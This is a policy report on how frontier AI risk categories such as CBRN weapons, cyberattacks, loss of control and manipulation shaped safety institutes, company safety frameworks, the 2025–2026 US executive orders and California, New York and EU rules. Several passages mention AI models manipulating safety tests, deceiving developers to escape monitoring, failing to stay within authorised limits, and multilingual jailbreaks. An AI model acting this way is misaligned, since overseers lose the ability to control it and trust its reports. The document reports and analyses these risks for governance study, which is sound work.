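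On 5 May 2026 the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older partnerships to reflect the new administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across government advise the centre through the TRAINS Taskforce. Companies can therefore now arrange classified tests through agreements with the Commerce Department's centre, whereas Biden had assigned those tests to other agencies.

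All of this remains voluntary. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that Congress has not given the centre permanent legal standing. Companies can decline to hand over a model, which gives them some influence over the tests. That influence probably favours subjects on which they want the government's help, such as nuclear secrets, over those where a bad score would only embarrass them.

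### Joint tests with Singapore and Japan

Singapore and Japan had also set up AI safety institutes by May 2024. Singapore's is based at Nanyang Technological University and has weaker ties to security agencies than the British one. In November 2024 it took part in a first joint exercise with the British and American institutes. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on its general academic knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and its tendency to invent facts that were missing from a text it was given.

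In a larger exercise in 2025, institutes including those of Singapore and Japan tested models in ten languages, covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. A model that refuses a harmful request in English may answer it in Malay or Telugu. Another exercise that year tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks.

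These exercises are good evidence that government institutes can run useful tests on subjects other than weapons. The split in the last exercise also fits the idea that institutes with closer security links choose security subjects. The exercises do not show that Singapore and Japan thought weapons unimportant. Both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, and Japan led the G7 process that produced a code with CBRN and cyber risks at the top.

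The choice of subjects also reflected what the partners could do together. In the first exercise, Britain and the United States, which have the closest security ties of any of the partners, joined Singapore in testing how models handled different languages and whether they invented facts. Institutes trying out shared methods for the first time had good reason to pick material they could publish, which ruled out a classified test of nuclear knowledge.

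## How did developers' safety frameworks make these categories decide releases?

The government institutes in Britain and the United States can test a model, but only its developer decides whether to release it. Frontier safety frameworks are the developers' own rules for that decision. The idea came from METR, a nonprofit that grew out of ARC Evals, the team that tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* credits METR with first proposing "Responsible Scaling Policies". Anthropic adopted one in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

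### From a threat scenario to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) shows most clearly how a worry about misuse becomes a rule about releases. It starts with a threat scenario, which describes who might do what with a model. In the biology scenario, someone outside government with only basic technical training uses a model to make a known biological or chemical weapon, and such attacks become more frequent.

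OpenAI then sets a matching capability threshold. A model reaches "High" if it gives such a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance", meaning help that the person could not have got from the tools of 2021. The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each model with the best chatbot already on sale, every step might look small even when the steps added up to a large change. A model reaches "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new agent, or make a biological threat from start to finish through connected equipment, with no human involved.

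Nobody can safely test for these abilities directly, so OpenAI uses automated tests as proxies, such as the virology questions it gave to Astra, and sets a cutoff score for each test in advance. If a model scores above the cutoff, an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and decides whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, hasn't crossed it, or needs slower and more expensive testing, such as a laboratory study. OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

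If the model has crossed the threshold, staff write a second report, which lists the ways the harm could still happen and the evidence that each safeguard works. Safeguards against malicious users include training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, and limiting access to trusted customers. The committee recommends whether to go ahead, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

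OpenAI can therefore release a model rated "High" once it is satisfied that the safeguards are good enough. For a model rated "Critical", it must also be satisfied with the safeguards during development.

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had a rule that sounded stricter. The company rated each risk before and after safeguards and would not release a model that was still above "medium" afterwards. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025, saying they had played no operational part in its work. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows developers' safety policies, wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the old version was "deeply confused" about safeguards against misuse and that the new one was not. The new version separates a model's capabilities from its safeguards, which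 the old ratings combined. For example, a filter can make a release safer without reducing the model's underlying capability in virology.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that the revision no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, which are models trained further for a particular purpose (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI still reviews decisions to let customers fine-tune a model. But if the original model was below "High", the company normally takes no extra measures for a fine-tuned version unless it has reason to expect a large jump in ability.

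### What companies promised in Seoul

Frameworks spread beyond the first few developers because 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the Seoul summit that followed the one at Bletchley. The signatories included Chinese, Korean, French and Emirati developers as well as American ones.

Each company agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and explain how the company would test whether a model had reached them. If the company could not keep the risks below those thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. This went further than the White House commitments of 2023, which set no thresholds.

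But the companies' agreement did not specify which risks needed thresholds, how high to set them, or who would check. A company could have met the terms with a framework that covered only fraud. The next day, the governments at the summit issued a separate, more specific statement, which named models that help non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons and models that evade human oversight. So the developers chose their own categories, though they had the governments' list to refer to.

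### Four companies' categories

Meta published its framework in February 2025, just before the deadline. The table lists it alongside the first and later versions of the three older frameworks.

| Framework | CBRN weapons | Cyberattacks | AI research, autonomy or loss of control | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Under a general threshold for catastrophic misuse, starting with biology | Under the same threshold, with tests planned | Yes, for models acting on their own | No |
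| Anthropic, July 2026 | Two thresholds, for chemical and biological weapons only | No | Yes, for automated research and for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings | No |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for autonomy | Yes |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons only | Yes | Yes, for AI self-improvement | No |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Biology only | Yes | Yes, for autonomy and AI research | No |
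| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for AI research and misalignment | Yes |
| Meta, February 2025 | Chemical and biological weapons only | Yes | No | No |

Biology is the only subject that all four companies have covered in every version. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of twelve companies, similarly found that thresholds for biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research were typical. The companies borrowed from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than twelve independent decisions would be. OpenAI, for example, notes in its framework that Meta's framework informed its criteria and Anthropic's inspired its documentation.

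Anthropic has changed its list the most. In 2023 it had one broad threshold for catastrophic misuse, and it planned to start with biology and then consult experts on the rest of CBRN and on cyber. It tied its thresholds to AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that grew stricter as models became more dangerous. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarises the policy after its October 2024 revision. Existing models needed ASL-2 safeguards, and a model that could help with CBRN weapons or autonomous research would need ASL-3. Cyber operations stayed on the list as something to investigate but had no threshold. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for substantial help to the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states, according to its public list of revisions (Anthropic, 2026).

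The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July 2026 and has four thresholds. Two concern weapons:

- A model reaches the threshold for non-novel weapons, known as CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
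- It reaches the threshold for novel weapons, CB-2, if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The weapon would have to be capable of damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

The gap between these thresholds is wide. A model could really help a trained team and still fall short of CB-2 if the team still needed a human specialist for the hardest parts. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its wording for novel weapons to better match the threat it had in mind, so a finding that a model is below CB-2 depends partly on which version the company applied.

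Anthropic no longer has a threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons, despite its work with the American nuclear agency, and it has none for cyber. Both subjects can still affect what it releases. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, has extra cyber safeguards. But outsiders have no published level of danger to compare those safeguards with.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, began with biology, extended the category to all of CBRN in February 2025, and added harmful manipulation that September. The new threshold covers models that someone could use to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways likely to cause severe harm. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its own framework five months earlier, and between the two changes none of the four companies had a threshold for it.

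### Why OpenAI removed persuasion

OpenAI planned to track persuasion as a risk from the start. Its update for the Bletchley summit listed persuasion alongside cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, and autonomy. The first framework had a "Critical" level for persuasion, which a model would reach if its content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Zvi Mowshowitz cites this level in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, his commentary on the revised framework.

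In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o "medium" for persuasion, just over the threshold for that rating, after measuring how far the model's writing shifted people's political opinions. It rated the same model "low" for cyber, biology and autonomy. Eight months later, OpenAI removed the persuasion category from its safety framework.

With the revision OpenAI published its criteria for a "Tracked Category", its term for a headline category. The risk must be:

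- plausible, with an identifiable path from the model's ability to severe harm
- measurable, with tests that closely track the potential for that harm
- severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage
- "net new", meaning that nobody could bring about the outcome on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021
- instantaneous or irremediable, so that people feel the harm at once or cannot prevent it from following

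OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit the criteria, citing its definition of severe harm. It also argued that many of the problems needed answers from society, such as laws on labelling AI-made content, and that its usage rules already banned political manipulation. It said it would keep looking for influence operations among its users.

The argument about society has some merit, since platforms can remove propaganda written by a model and journalists can rebut it, whereas nobody can recall a virus. But Mowshowitz replied that OpenAI still had to do its part even if others also needed to act. He had asked o3, one of OpenAI's own models, to assess the company's reasoning. The response called it "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended bringing persuasion back at least as a subject for research, though this isn't strong evidence. His better point is that OpenAI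 didn't keep persuasion even as a research subject. He considered its inclusion one of the best features of the first framework, and its absence from other companies' frameworks a serious omission.

The requirement that harm be severe cannot explain the removal on its own. A model that could talk almost anyone into anything could plainly cause thousands of deaths, so OpenAI must have judged such a model implausible or thought only of milder forms of persuasion. The last criterion probably excludes more of the risks from persuasion. It rules out slow harms, however large, unless nothing can be done to stop them. Propaganda usually does its damage slowly, through many small changes of opinion, and people can try to correct it along the way.

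OpenAI also published these criteria sixteen months after it chose its categories, so they can explain which ones it kept in 2025, but they are not a record of why it chose weapons and hacking in 2023. In describing how it selects categories, the company mentions its own research, academics and industry bodies, along with "the U.S. government and its partners" and legal and policy mandates. Official priorities were therefore a stated influence, though OpenAI does not say how much weight it gave them.

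### Measurement and danger

Meta's framework, which OpenAI credits, already had close equivalents of four of OpenAI's five criteria. The fifth, that a risk be measurable, appears to be OpenAI's addition. A company would want this requirement because a threshold without a test can't trigger anything, and staff enforcing it would be arguing about impressions.

Whether a risk can be measured may also have affected which dangers count. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of its headline categories and into a new group called Research Categories, for risks it studies but has not given "High" and "Critical" levels. It did so because a would-be bomb-maker faces large physical obstacles, such as the need for fissile material, and because nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". The physical obstacles make the threat less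 plausible for most people and would justify a lower priority even if good tests existed, whereas classification is only a measurement problem. OpenAI did not say which reason weighed more.

OpenAI treated autonomy similarly, splitting the old category in three. AI self-improvement kept its status because the company considered it a distinct, plausible risk and had separate tests for it. The ability to carry out long tasks without direction and the ability to survive and spread became Research Categories because their threat models were not yet mature enough, although both would presumably be at least as frightening if models acquired them.

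Anthropic makes the same kind of choice more openly. Its threshold for automated research covers any field, such as energy, robotics, weapons development or AI, in which very fast progress could threaten international security. But for now the company tests only AI research, partly because it finds this "more tractable to assess than capabilities in other domains". It also gives two reasons that concern danger: current models are probably strongest in this field, and faster AI research would bring on all the other risks sooner.

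Still, a risk doesn't always get a threshold just because there is a good test for it. Cyber is probably the easiest of these risks to measure, yet Anthropic has no threshold for it. OpenAI had persuasion scores for GPT-4o and dropped the category. Shifts in survey answers may track the potential for mass harm too loosely to be a good measure of persuasion risk, but the same objection applies to multiple-choice questions on virology.

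Developers can also set a threshold without a good test. Google DeepMind set one for manipulation even though it is difficult to measure, and Anthropic has one for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, where the system may be able to detect and manipulate the tests. Anthropic can do this because its current policy calls for "a strong argument" that the risk is low and does not tie each threshold to a score. The argument can draw on what a system has access to and how closely staff watch it, as well as on tests. But readers find it harder to tell whether an argument has failed than whether a score has exceeded a limit.

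OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* restores harmful manipulation to the list of risks that OpenAI applies to its models, but without a test for it. The framework, written in 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, also covers cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. It counts a risk as severe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the level in the *Preparedness Framework*. Cyber and CBRN each have three tiers of danger, but manipulation has none. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks that monitoring after release will often work better than testing before it. The framework also names nuclear and radiological weapons again, but the CBRN tiers that could trigger safeguards describe only biological and chemical threats.

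This evidence suggests that once a risk passes some minimum severity, how measurable it is matters about as much as how dangerous it is. Measurability affects whether a category has working thresholds more than whether the company lists the category at all. This favors subjects for which outside experts had already built tests, as they had for biology and hacking by 2023. Less money and attention had gone into tests for large-scale manipulation, and a company that waits for a good test before setting a threshold has less reason to pay for developing that test.

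### The precautionary rating of ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer. It was the first product the company treated as "High" in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, its threshold for "High", but it applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution. Anthropic had made a similar choice two months earlier, when it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protection.

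The rating changed the conditions of the release but didn't stop it. OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model then judged whether the answer contained material the system should block. The company could also suspend accounts and report serious cases to the police.

OpenAI has since described the practice in general terms in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. The logic depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose unnecessary safeguards cost an amount C, and going without necessary ones costs an expected loss L. If p is the probability that the model is over the threshold, and the safeguards work, then adding them is worthwhile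 when

p × L > C

If L is ten thousand times C, the company should add the safeguards whenever p is above one in ten thousand. These numbers are only an illustration, but the same reasoning could lead a careful company to rate a model "High" while thinking it probably is not. The rating is therefore a poor guide to how likely the danger is.

OpenAI explains that some tests can help rule out a dangerous capability but can't establish that a model has it. A model that fails to answer basic questions about virology is unlikely to be much help with a weapon, but answering them all doesn't show that it would be. As models improve, they pass more of these tests, and the developer runs out of ways to show that a model is safe without having found that it is dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic described the same difficulty in assessing whether models could automate research. It judged that Claude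 Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but wrote that it was becoming harder to be confident and that the assessments were "more subjective than we would like".

Precaution means that a biologist with an ordinary question may be refused, so Anthropic exempts some trusted users from its filters. Such refusals are probably justified for a risk of this size. However, a company takes precautions under uncertainty only for risks that are already on its list. OpenAI abolished its "High" level for persuasion in April 2025, so in July it had no such level to rule in or out. The choice of categories therefore determines which tests a company runs and, more importantly, where it treats uncertainty as a reason for caution.

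### How firmly the thresholds bind

OpenAI wrote in 2023 that safety required "proactive, science-based determinations of when and how it is safe to proceed". Anthropic's first policy made a more concrete promise to pause development and deployment if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. The 2024 revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, again committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks acceptable.

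Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, weakened that promise. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations if others don't. It explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay development as needed if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. In other cases, it says it would strongly consider pausing.

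Anthropic's reasoning is coherent, but its promise binds it least when competition is strongest, which is when a company is most tempted to compromise on safety. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar but narrower exception. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided it says so publicly, overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and it remains more protective than the other company.

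Outsiders have only limited ways to check any of this. In an October 2024 self-review, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and that some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. It judged the risk minimal. The delay hardly matters, but weak testing could make a model appear to be below a threshold it had reached. Under the current policy, Anthropic pays for an outside review of its procedures about once a year. A risk report must undergo full external review only if it covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The trust that helps oversee the company can ask for such a review at other times.

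OpenAI's handling of its "Critical" level shows how much discretion a company has under its own rules. In April 2025 it wrote that it would halt further development of a model at that level in cyber until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also expected to update the framework before it had such a model. On 7 August 2026 it concluded that Astra might have reached that level. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still promised to "evolve" the framework. By then the company had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and stopped much of its work with Astra, but let some of it continue under new security rules. When OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" on 1 September, it linked to the 2025 version of the framework.

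The threshold clearly had an effect, since OpenAI reported great cost and delay to its research. But the company wrote the standard for ending the halt and judged for itself whether it had met that standard. A framework of this kind makes it expensive and embarrassing for a company to ignore a dangerous result in a listed category, but the company still makes the decision.

A company can also hold back a model for reasons outside the listed categories. In September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, confirms that the company was holding the model back until it met OpenAI's safety standards. OpenAI's 2025 framework has no alignment threshold for public release, but the November paper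 describes new requirements for evidence of alignment and for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

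## Why did the focus survive the repeal of the executive order?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. He included it in a batch of "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The repeal removed the basis for requiring reports on large training runs, along with the lower computing threshold for models trained on biological data.

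The focus survived partly because companies had never depended on the order for a reason to test for biology and hacking. The repeal did not affect the developers' own frameworks or the promises that companies had made in Seoul, and the leading developers had already hired specialists and built tests. Governments, including the one that repealed the order, also continued to name the same risks.

### The AI Action Plan

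In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, a set of recommendations meant mainly to speed up American AI development. Vice President Vance had told a summit in Paris that February that he was not there to talk about AI safety. But *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe, found several AI safety concerns in the plan. The plan covers cyberattacks and "CBRNE" risks (CBRN plus explosives), and has sections on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work internally.

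*Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) quotes the plan's warning that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future". Like Amodei's testimony two years earlier, the warning was a prediction about later models.

Some of the plan's biological measures closely resemble Biden's. According to *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a commentary from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, Biden's order used federal research funding to make laboratories buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen their orders. Trump renewed the idea in a May 2025 order, and the plan then called for enforcement in place of voluntary promises. The commentary also found that the plan's evaluations of frontier models, led by the renamed American institute, matched a provision in Biden's national security memorandum.

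The plan treated other parts of Biden's policy differently, recommending that references to misinformation, diversity and climate change be removed from NIST's guide to AI risks. It did support safeguards against deepfakes, according to the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*. The White House again named a harm outside national security in its March 2026 proposals to Congress. Fox News' *White House unveils its first federal AI framework* reports that the White House asked for stronger law enforcement against AI impersonation scams, and for agencies with enough technical skill to understand what frontier models mean for national security. The government would therefore study the models to address weapons and hacking, but deal with scams by pursuing the people who commit them.

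This division probably explains much of why the focus survived. An administration that opposed regulation and saw some safety policies as censorship could still accept tests for weapons and hacking because, unlike tests for bias or misinformation, they looked like ordinary security work.

### State laws on catastrophic risk

California's governor signed the first state law on frontier models on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of these things:

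- giving expert-level help with creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user

The wording on cyberattacks is narrower than in the federal documents. If a criminal closely directs a model through an attack on a power company, the attack does not fit the second description, however much the model helps. For weapons, the law does cover help to people. The legislature cited "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking" in its findings as an example of the concern, so the gap may not be deliberate.

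The definition also excludes information that anyone could find in a substantially similar form without a foundation model, which makes a version of uplift part of the law.

The single-incident rule excludes most societal harms from the definition. A hiring model that unfairly rejected a million applicants would kill nobody and destroy no property, so the result would not count as catastrophic under the law.

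SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework, follow it, and report their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. Companies still set their own capability thresholds. The legislature noted that major developers already treated such frameworks as best practice, but that not all of them reported enough. The list of risks had by then passed from the White House to the companies and back into law, so its inclusion in SB 53 is weak evidence that the legislature assessed the risks afresh.

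California also kept Biden's general threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not his lower one for biology. Hopkins puts the training of Evo 2, a model that learned from DNA, at 2.25 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about 22 times Biden's biological threshold but only about 2% of California's. She thinks a very small number of specialist biology models deserve federal evaluation alongside the large chatbots, because they might help design pathogens that existing medicines cannot treat. The state law therefore names biological weapons but leaves out some of the models that could increase the worst harm such weapons might do.

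The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the definitions match. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

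Neither state law would have done much about the best-known incident of 2026, the one at Hugging Face. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 9 September, reported that the laws do not cover it. Under their definitions, most reportable incidents involve death, injury or harm on the catastrophic scale. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurts nobody and costs well under $1 billion can easily fall outside these definitions.

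### Europe adds manipulation

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also came out in July 2025. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lists four risks that the developer of a very powerful model must always assess: CBRN weapons, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large numbers of people, or of people who make important decisions.

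Independent experts drafted the code for the European Commission and revised it after comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. They worked from a law on "systemic risk", a term that covers harm to fundamental rights and society as well as to public safety, so they had more reason than American officials to include manipulation. But they also built on earlier work. The AI Act's introduction lists the G7's risks of October 2023 in much the same order, and the G7 had borrowed heavily from the White House.

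Three of the code's four risks were therefore already in American texts. Biden's definition included evasion of human control, and California's law includes it too. Only manipulation was missing, because neither text would apply to someone who used a model to mislead voters. Biden's order mentioned deception as a way for a model to escape oversight, and California's law covers theft by false pretence when an unsupervised model commits it.

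The European addition had some effect on companies, since OpenAI put manipulation back on its list of risks in the framework it wrote partly to meet European rules.

The table compares these lists with Biden's definition and with Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026.

| Document | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control | Other risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | CBRN | Yes | Yes | None in the definition |
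| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | CBRN | Yes | Yes | Harmful manipulation |
| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | CBRN and explosives | Yes | As a subject for research | Deepfakes; hidden backdoors in foreign AI |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | CBRN | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes | Serious crimes by an unsupervised model |
| New York's RAISE Act, final version March 2026 | CBRN | Only without meaningful human oversight | Yes | Serious crimes by an unsupervised model |
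| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | None | Yes | None | None |

### Executive Order 14409

Trump's order is the closest thing to a replacement for Biden's, but it covers only one of the old subjects. *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (Axios, 2026) links the White House's change of course to models that could find security flaws very quickly and precisely, beginning with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had invited AI executives to the signing of a nearly identical draft in late May, then abruptly postponed it.

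Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not define its main term, "covered frontier model". Instead, it gives agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose the level at which a model qualifies. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the decision after consulting other officials.

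Agencies also had to design a voluntary review with developers, which works in three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model still under development qualifies as a covered frontier model.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access to strengthen critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities.

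The 30 days are therefore a head start over the trusted partners, who get the model before the public. Earlier drafts allowed 90 days, according to a commentary by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. The order also states that its section on frontier models does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

Much of the order is about using AI for defence. Trump told agencies to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and fixes, and to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The White House commitments of 2023 also said that hacking skills can help defenders. In Trump's order, that idea shapes the whole policy, because the government wants to see a dangerous model early partly so that defenders can use it first.

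Unlike Biden's reporting rule, the order classifies models by their capabilities, as Gupta and Reddie recommend, so an efficient model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations could qualify. However, only people with access to the classified tests can know what the new threshold is, whereas any company could compare its computing budget with Biden's threshold.

Even under the voluntary part of the order, a company can decline to submit a model but cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment, and may never learn the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected, "Being labeled a 'covered frontier model' isn't voluntary at all." The order attaches no duty to the label, so his objection is mainly about what a later government might do with it. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had separately required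 Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities, so companies had some reason to doubt that officials would always rely on voluntary cooperation.

The order never mentions biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, possibly because the Action Plan already seemed to deal with them. A simpler explanation is that hacking was the danger models had just demonstrated.

### What agencies have done since June

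On 3 August the White House said it had finished the voluntary framework on time but would not reveal its contents or who had seen it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through it with companies the next day, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) later reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. The framework does not clearly define either of those last two terms. "National security risks" could include help with biological weapons, which would make the framework broader than the order, but outsiders cannot tell whether officials read the term that way.

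During the 30-day review, a developer would have to restrict its employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. They asked companies for versions as close as possible to the final product, which makes sense because further training can change a model's abilities.

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials told companies they were considering adding open models, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds alone, since nobody can recall weights once people have copied them. The administration's support for open models and its wish to avoid regulation explain the exclusion better.

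Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) found that much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what its thresholds were or who the trusted partners would be. In September, an Axios source still described the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

Later steps dealt mostly with company self-regulation, law enforcement and cybersecurity. On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to follow up on problems. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* notes that it creates no enforceable federal requirement. In November the Justice Department announced a task force on misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, which Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence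 Task Force* (2026) describes. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.)

A separate presidential task force met on 12 November to discuss how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical sectors to report AI-powered cyberattacks. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that it also discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents. On 2 December the NSA and two other cybersecurity offices said AI developers had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The three offices saw no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026).

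### Biology on the list and in the budget

The government lost many of the people who worked on biological threats, even as biological weapons stayed on official lists. *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, a *Washington Post* report in the *Philadelphia Inquirer*, describes a White House biosecurity team of up to 30 people at the end of Biden's term that shrank quickly after Trump took office. At times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity, according to three former officials. One would expect the government to have kept these people if biological weapons had stayed on the lists because national-security officials considered them an urgent threat.

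The National Security Council's health-security unit closed, and reorganisations broke up parts of the intelligence and homeland-security offices responsible for biological threats. The people who later covered the subject included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND and two CIA employees with little expertise in it. The White House also removed all the staff of its pandemic office and revived the office only when Ebola spread in Africa in the spring of 2026.

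The policy on synthetic DNA suffered too. Trump ordered a revised version by August 2025, and the Action Plan called for stronger enforcement. A White House official said that Biden's version was inadequate and technically limited, and that the administration was working on a stronger one, but more than a year after the deadline the revision had not appeared.

The account of staffing comes largely from former officials who spoke anonymously, some of whom may have disliked the new administration. The missed deadline is easier to check. Spending also fell less than the loss of White House staff might suggest. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, found that biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and declined slightly in Trump's first year, though the administration proposed further cuts.

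These facts count against using official lists to measure what a government cares about most. Adding biology to a plan costs almost nothing, while hiring specialists, checking DNA orders and running evaluations require money every year. The people who decided to cut health-security staff probably didn't write the Action Plan, so the two policies may reflect separate decisions.

Changes in the evidence can't explain the cuts either, because OpenAI was becoming more worried about its models while the government had fewer specialists to judge whether those worries were justified. In July 2025, the month of the Action Plan, OpenAI first treated a product as "High" in biology and hosted more than 50 government experts to discuss biological defence.

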